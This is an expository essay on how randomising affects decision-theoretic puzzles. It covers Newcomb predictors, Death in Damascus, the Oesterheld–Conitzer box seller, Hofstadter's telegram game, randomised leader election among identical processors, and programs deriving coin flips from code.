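An agent's decision to flip a coin may be evidence of what its clone has decided, even though the result of the flip is not. Suppose the agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma decides to let a fair coin choose which button to press. If the clone has the same inputs and its procedure is otherwise deterministic, the clone has also decided to let a coin choose. The agent can be sure of this and still not know which button the clone will press.

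### Predictors that face a randomising agent

Newcomb's problem becomes unclear if the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take one box or two. Nozick's 1969 paper therefore stipulates that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will consciously randomise, whether by tossing a coin or by acting on the colour of the next thing the agent sees. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* credits the rule to Newcomb.

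The rule isn't always needed. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a predictor that reads the agent's probabilities. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, a predictor of accuracy α predicts this with probability

*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor (α = 1) therefore fills the box with probability *p*. With the usual prizes, the agent's expected winnings are $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*). A fair coin yields $500,500, about half what the agent would get by always taking one box. For any accuracy, expected winnings are linear in *p*, so randomising never beats the better of the two definite choices. Taking one box is better whenever α is above 0.5005. In the experiments, the best choice switched at α = 0.55, which matches the formula if the visible prize is a tenth of the hidden one,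 and a learning agent found the best policy both above and below that threshold.

A predictor that fills the box whenever the agent is more likely than not to take one box would leave a loophole. An agent that takes one box 51% of the time would always find the million and would collect the extra thousand 49% of the time, for an average of $1,000,490. Nozick's rule closes this loophole by punishing the agent for how it chooses. Some people will find that unfair, since a predictor could just as easily punish agents for using any particular decision theory.

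#### Games that reward being unpredictable

In other games, randomising clearly helps. Suppose an operator simulates an agent and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes the agent won't pick. A deterministic agent always finds its box empty. An agent does better if it can toss a coin that the operator can't predict. If it picks the left box with probability *p*, the operator puts the dollar in the box it is less likely to pick, so the agent wins with probability equal to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. It does best by tossing a fair coin, which wins half the time.

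*Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a test, from work by Joyce and Gibbard, that a causal theorist can apply to such games. An act passes, or "self-ratifies", if it still has the best expected effects once the agent accounts for the evidence that it will perform that act. Suppose a player of matching pennies faces an opponent who predicts accurately. If the player will choose heads, the opponent has probably predicted it, so tails would be better, and heads fails. Tails fails for the same reason, but tossing a coin passes.

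Randomness can also make trust harder. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that Alice can lend Bob $100,000. Bob's robot then either cooperates, which earns Alice and Bob $20,000 each, or defects and steals the loan. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot before deciding whether to lend. If the simulation shows the robot's actual move, the game has an equilibrium in which both people do better on average than if Alice made no loan.

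That equilibrium disappears when the simulation reveals only the robot's probabilities. Bob would rather use a robot that cooperates 99% of the time than one that always cooperates, since Alice would still lend. He can keep lowering the rate to 5/6, where Alice gains nothing on average by lending. She would then never recover the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulating she doesn't lend.

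Kovařík and colleagues found that a third option can restore trust. Suppose Alice can also trust Bob partially. Each then gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and the robot can steal only $25,000 if it defects. Alice prefers partial trust to full trust if the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time. Partial trust is worse for Bob, so he has a reason to keep the rate at about 88%, where full trust is still profitable for Alice. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly submits a robot that cooperates at this rate and occasionally one that always defects. Both players profit if the simulation is cheap enough.

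#### Paying for a coin that Death can't predict

Ahmed has used randomising to argue against causal decision theory. In the example, a traveller must either stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted where the traveller will be and is waiting there. For a small fee, the traveller can let a coin decide, and Death can't predict how the coin will land. Paying raises the chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) also finds that an evidential agent should use the coin.

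A causal agent seems to have no reason to pay for the coin. If it thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, it expects a 50% chance of survival whatever it does, so it would rather keep the fee. A reply to Ahmed, also called *Dicing with death*, argues that this ignores how the agent's expectations change as it deliberates. Once it leans towards Aleppo, it should expect Death there and lean back towards Damascus. It settles only when it is exactly undecided, and then something other than reasoning has to break the tie. How well it does depends on whether Death can predict the tie-breaker. The table gives the average results if survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the coin costs *d*.

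| What Death can predict | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-breaker only | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument requires that Death can predict the tie-breaker but not the coin. The reply denies that a causal agent would stay undecided in that case, since the agent would know that indecision meant certain death. But the agent couldn't settle on tossing the coin either. If it were sure it would toss, it would think Death's location didn't depend on where it went, so going straight to Aleppo would offer the same chance of survival for free. The reply concludes that no choice is stable, but allows that deciding to toss is the best of the unstable ones.

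In the reply's example, the traveller must give up both arms to get the coin, which is meant to make this seem less odd. Someone who was confident of tossing the coin might then well think that walking to Aleppo was better. The example works mostly because losing both arms is so bad. If the coin cost a penny, few people would hesitate.

For a software agent, the tie-breaker is part of the program. If it is deterministic, anyone with a clone of the agent and the same inputs can predict its result. If it uses unpredictable bits, the agent can already randomize its choice and doesn't need to buy a coin. So the case that causes trouble for the causal theorist is ordinary for deterministic software.

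#### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who can profit from this kind of agent. She offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows this.

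A buyer who takes a box finds $3 in it only 25% of the time, so on average the purchase loses 25 cents. An evidential agent therefore buys nothing. A causal agent reasons differently, because its purchase can't change what is in the boxes:

1. The seller predicted box 1, box 2 or neither. Whichever it was, at least one box contains money.
2. The agent's probabilities that box 1 and box 2 contain money therefore add up to at least 1.
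3. So at least one box has a probability of one half or more.
4. That box is worth at least $1.50 on average and costs $1, so the agent should buy it.

The agent expects to gain at least 50 cents, but once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller can be much less accurate than this. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal agent values one of them at $1.05 or more, but the box it buys is worth only 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer think most people are at least this predictable. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

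The buyer could gain 50 cents on average by tossing a coin, because the seller would then be right only half the time. But Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that ordinary causal decision theory never requires a coin toss. At most, it permits one when both boxes seem equally good, and an agent that breaks ties alphabetically follows the theory just as well. If one box always contains an extra cent, the boxes may not seem equally good.

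A causal theorist might therefore add the self-ratification test to the theory. All three options, including buying nothing, fail the test, but tossing a fair coin to choose between the boxes passes. The seller can respond with a rule like Nozick's, leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. Tossing the coin then fails too, because a buyer who expects to toss it also expects the boxes to be empty and would rather keep the dollar. The decision to toss a coin can be as predictable as any other, even though the buyer may not know how the coin will land.

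A seller with a copy of the buyer's program could apply such a rule without understanding the program. She could run the copy twice with fresh random bits, leave both boxes empty if the two runs chose different boxes, and otherwise put $3 in the box that neither run chose. If the buyer picks box 1 with probability *p* and box 2 otherwise, the purchased box would contain money with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. So a buyer who always bought a box would lose at least 25 cents on average.

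An orthodox causal buyer who expects empty boxes may decline to buy. But Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a seller who empties the boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing a coin would then *cause* the buyer to lose the money, so a causal agent would never do it. It would go back to choosing a box without a coin, and the original scheme would work again.

An earlier offer can turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The causal agent knows that on Tuesday it would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays, even though it could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

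Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their original case as a devastating counterexample to orthodox causal decision theory. Randomising doesn't seem to rescue the theory, because it would then give good advice only to agents that can randomise. A deterministic program can't surprise someone who has its code and inputs, but a decision theory should still recommend sensible choices for it. A causal theorist can more plausibly object to sellers who punish randomising, but the sellers in the original scheme don't punish it.

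### When copies gain from randomness

Deterministic clones always choose the same side of a penny, so they always lose a game that rewards choosing different sides. If each clone instead tosses its own coin that lands heads with probability *p*, they choose different sides with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is highest, at one half, when *p* is one half.

Independent coins help much more if the clones can talk. A reader of *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* with a background in distributed computing suggested that each clone toss a coin *n* times, write the results as a binary number, and send it to the other. The clone with the smaller number chooses one side, and the other clone chooses the other. If the numbers are equal, each clone tosses a coin to choose a side. With ten tosses, the numbers are equal once in 1,024 games, and the final tosses differ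 in half of those, so the clones lose only about once in 2,048 games.

#### Twenty players and one telegram

Hofstadter invented a version of this problem for twenty players who can't communicate. A trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, none of whom knows who the others are. Each may send a telegram for free. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody wins.

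If all twenty reason alike and none of them randomises, either everybody sends a telegram or nobody does, and both outcomes are worthless. Suppose instead that each sends one with probability *p*. There are twenty ways to have a single sender, so the chance that somebody wins is

20 × *p* × (1 − *p*)¹⁹.

The chance that exactly one person sends a telegram is largest when each player sends one with probability *p* = 1/20, where it equals 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. Nobody sends a telegram about 36% of the time, and two or more people do so about 26% of the time. Each player has a chance of just under 2% of winning the billion. With *N* players, the best probability of sending is 1/*N*, and the chance of a winner falls towards 1/*e*, or about 37%, as *N* grows.

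Many people told Hofstadter that a player whose die came up "don't send" should send a telegram anyway, since a player who stays silent is sure to win nothing. He replied that someone who does this never decided to abide by the die. He also imagined a button that rolls the die and immediately acts on the result, for players who don't trust their willpower.

The reply won't satisfy a causal theorist. If the other nineteen abide by their dice, a player who sends a telegram whatever the roll wins 38% of the time, and sending one never leaves the player worse off. The superrational player answers that everyone else with a bad roll would think the same way, so nearly everyone would send. The two disagree in the same way over the twin prisoner's dilemma, which has no dice.

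Even superrational players might need the button, however, because a rule that was best before the roll can look worse to some of them afterward. After a bad roll, a player could roll again and send with probability 1/20. If everyone with a bad roll did this, each of them would have about a 0.7% chance of winning instead of none. But each player's overall chance of sending would rise to 9.75%, and the chance that anybody won would fall from 38% to about 28%.

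#### Electing a leader with coins

Identical processors can use the same idea to choose a leader, and unlike Hofstadter's players, they can try again if it fails. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, give a method for processors in a ring that know how many of them there are. At first all of them are active. In each round:

1. Each active processor becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, where *a* is the number of active processors.
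2. Each candidate sends a message, which they call a pebble, all the way round the ring. By counting pebbles, every processor learns how many candidates there are.
3. If there is exactly one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they remain active. If there are none, the round has no effect, and the same processors try again.

The first round is the telegram problem, so twenty processors have a 38% chance of finishing in one round. Two processors need two rounds on average. The average rises only to about 2.44 for very large rings, because when a round fails with more than one candidate, usually only a few are left. No number of rounds is certain to be enough, since the coins could keep landing badly, but the chance of this shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

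The processors can finish sooner by recording when each pebble passes as well as counting the pebbles. Two pebbles are enough to tell all the processors apart if the distance between them is longer in one direction round the ring than in the other. If an average of one processor per round sends a pebble, this method lowers the average number of rounds to about 1.58 in large rings.

Kowalski, Krysta and Kutten (2025), in *What Is the Minimum Number of Random Bits Required for Computability*, prove that some networks need at least one random bit per processor, and that one each is also enough to elect a leader with high probability. Because one bit can only divide the processors into two groups, their method for general networks combines bits from many processors. Each processor sends out a token that travels around collecting the bits of the processors it visits, until the tokens hold long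 strings that are almost certainly all different. This method is very slow, and it depends on there being many processors, since two clones with one bit each draw the same bit half the time.

Fraigniaud and colleagues work out when processors can elect a leader if some of them share a source of random bits. If the processors communicate only by posting messages on a common board, they can elect a leader only if at least one of them has a source to itself, because any two with the same source will always stay identical. If each pair has a private channel instead, the processors can be sure of electing a leader only if the numbers of processors on each source have no common factor above 1.

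If two processors share one source of randomness and three share another, they can't choose a leader when they communicate through a common board. With private channels, each of the two can pair off with one of the three, and the one left over becomes the leader. If the groups have two and four processors, the channels may be arranged so that every processor always has at least one double, and then none can be singled out as leader. Likewise, two clones can elect a leader if each has its own coin, but may never succeed if they share one.

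#### Cooperating some of the time

In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, clones don't gain by randomising. Suppose both cooperate with the same probability *p*, using independent coins. As Hofstadter calculated, payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give each player an average of 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which keeps rising until *p* is 1. In the million-dollar game the average is $1,000 + $999,000 × *p*, so certain cooperation is again best. (One of Hofstadter's twenty friends, Chris Morgan, did toss a coin, and it told him to cooperate.)

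The answer changes if the temptation to defect is large enough. With payoffs T, R, P and S, each player's average is

*p*²R + *p*(1 − *p*)(S + T) + (1 − *p*)²P.

If T is 10, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, each player's average payoff is 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*². It is largest when each cooperates with probability *p* = 2/3, which gives about 3.67, compared with 3 if both always cooperate. When clones sometimes defect, they both cooperate less often, but each has a chance of getting 10 as the only defector. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, independent mixing can beat full cooperation in a symmetric game when R is less than the average of T and S, which is 5 here.

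The clones would do better still if exactly one of them, chosen at random, defected each time. Each would then get 5 on average. They can't do this reliably by flipping separate coins, or at all by following a public signal that is identical for both. They need a signal that differs between them, such as a traffic light that shows red on one road and green on the other. A participant in the discussion of the penny games suggested that practices such as reading entrails may have similarly given people an outside signal to coordinate on.

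A causal agent won't keep to the 2/3 rule, because if its clone cooperates two-thirds of the time, always defecting is worth 7, almost twice as much as following the rule. An evidential agent has a reason to obey its coin whichever way it lands. If the coin lands on cooperate, obeying is worth 2. Disobeying is evidence that the clone would also disobey that result, in which case both always defect and get 1. If the coin lands on defect, obeying is worth 7, while disobeying is evidence that both always cooperate and get 3.

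### Making a coin out of code

Suppose two programs that can read each other's code must decide which of them gets a painting. Both would accept a fair coin toss, but neither has a source of random bits. They might try to simulate a toss, for example by feeding both programs' code into a scrambling function and checking whether the result is odd or even.

The two programs' texts completely determine the result, so it isn't random. At best, it is unpredictable to the programmers. If one programmer sees the other's program first, they can keep adding harmless comments to their own until they get the result they want, which takes two tries on average. The programmers can prevent this by committing to their programs before either sees the other's, but then the uncertainty comes from their choices and not from the code alone.

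The programs could instead use a fact that neither has calculated yet, such as whether some very distant digit of π is odd. Odd and even are equally likely to a program that can't calculate the digit in time, but a faster program could calculate it and agree to the bet only when it would win. Each program could inspect the other's code for this kind of cheating. But someone might have calculated the digit beforehand and written a program that proposes that digit, with nothing in the code to show why it was chosen.

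Exact copies can't cheat each other this way, because neither can calculate anything the other can't. The digit works as a shared coin for them, and it can even make their joint choice unpredictable to slower outsiders. But it can't settle which of them gets the painting, because both would claim it or both would give it up. To settle that, they would need separate coins or some difference between their rooms.
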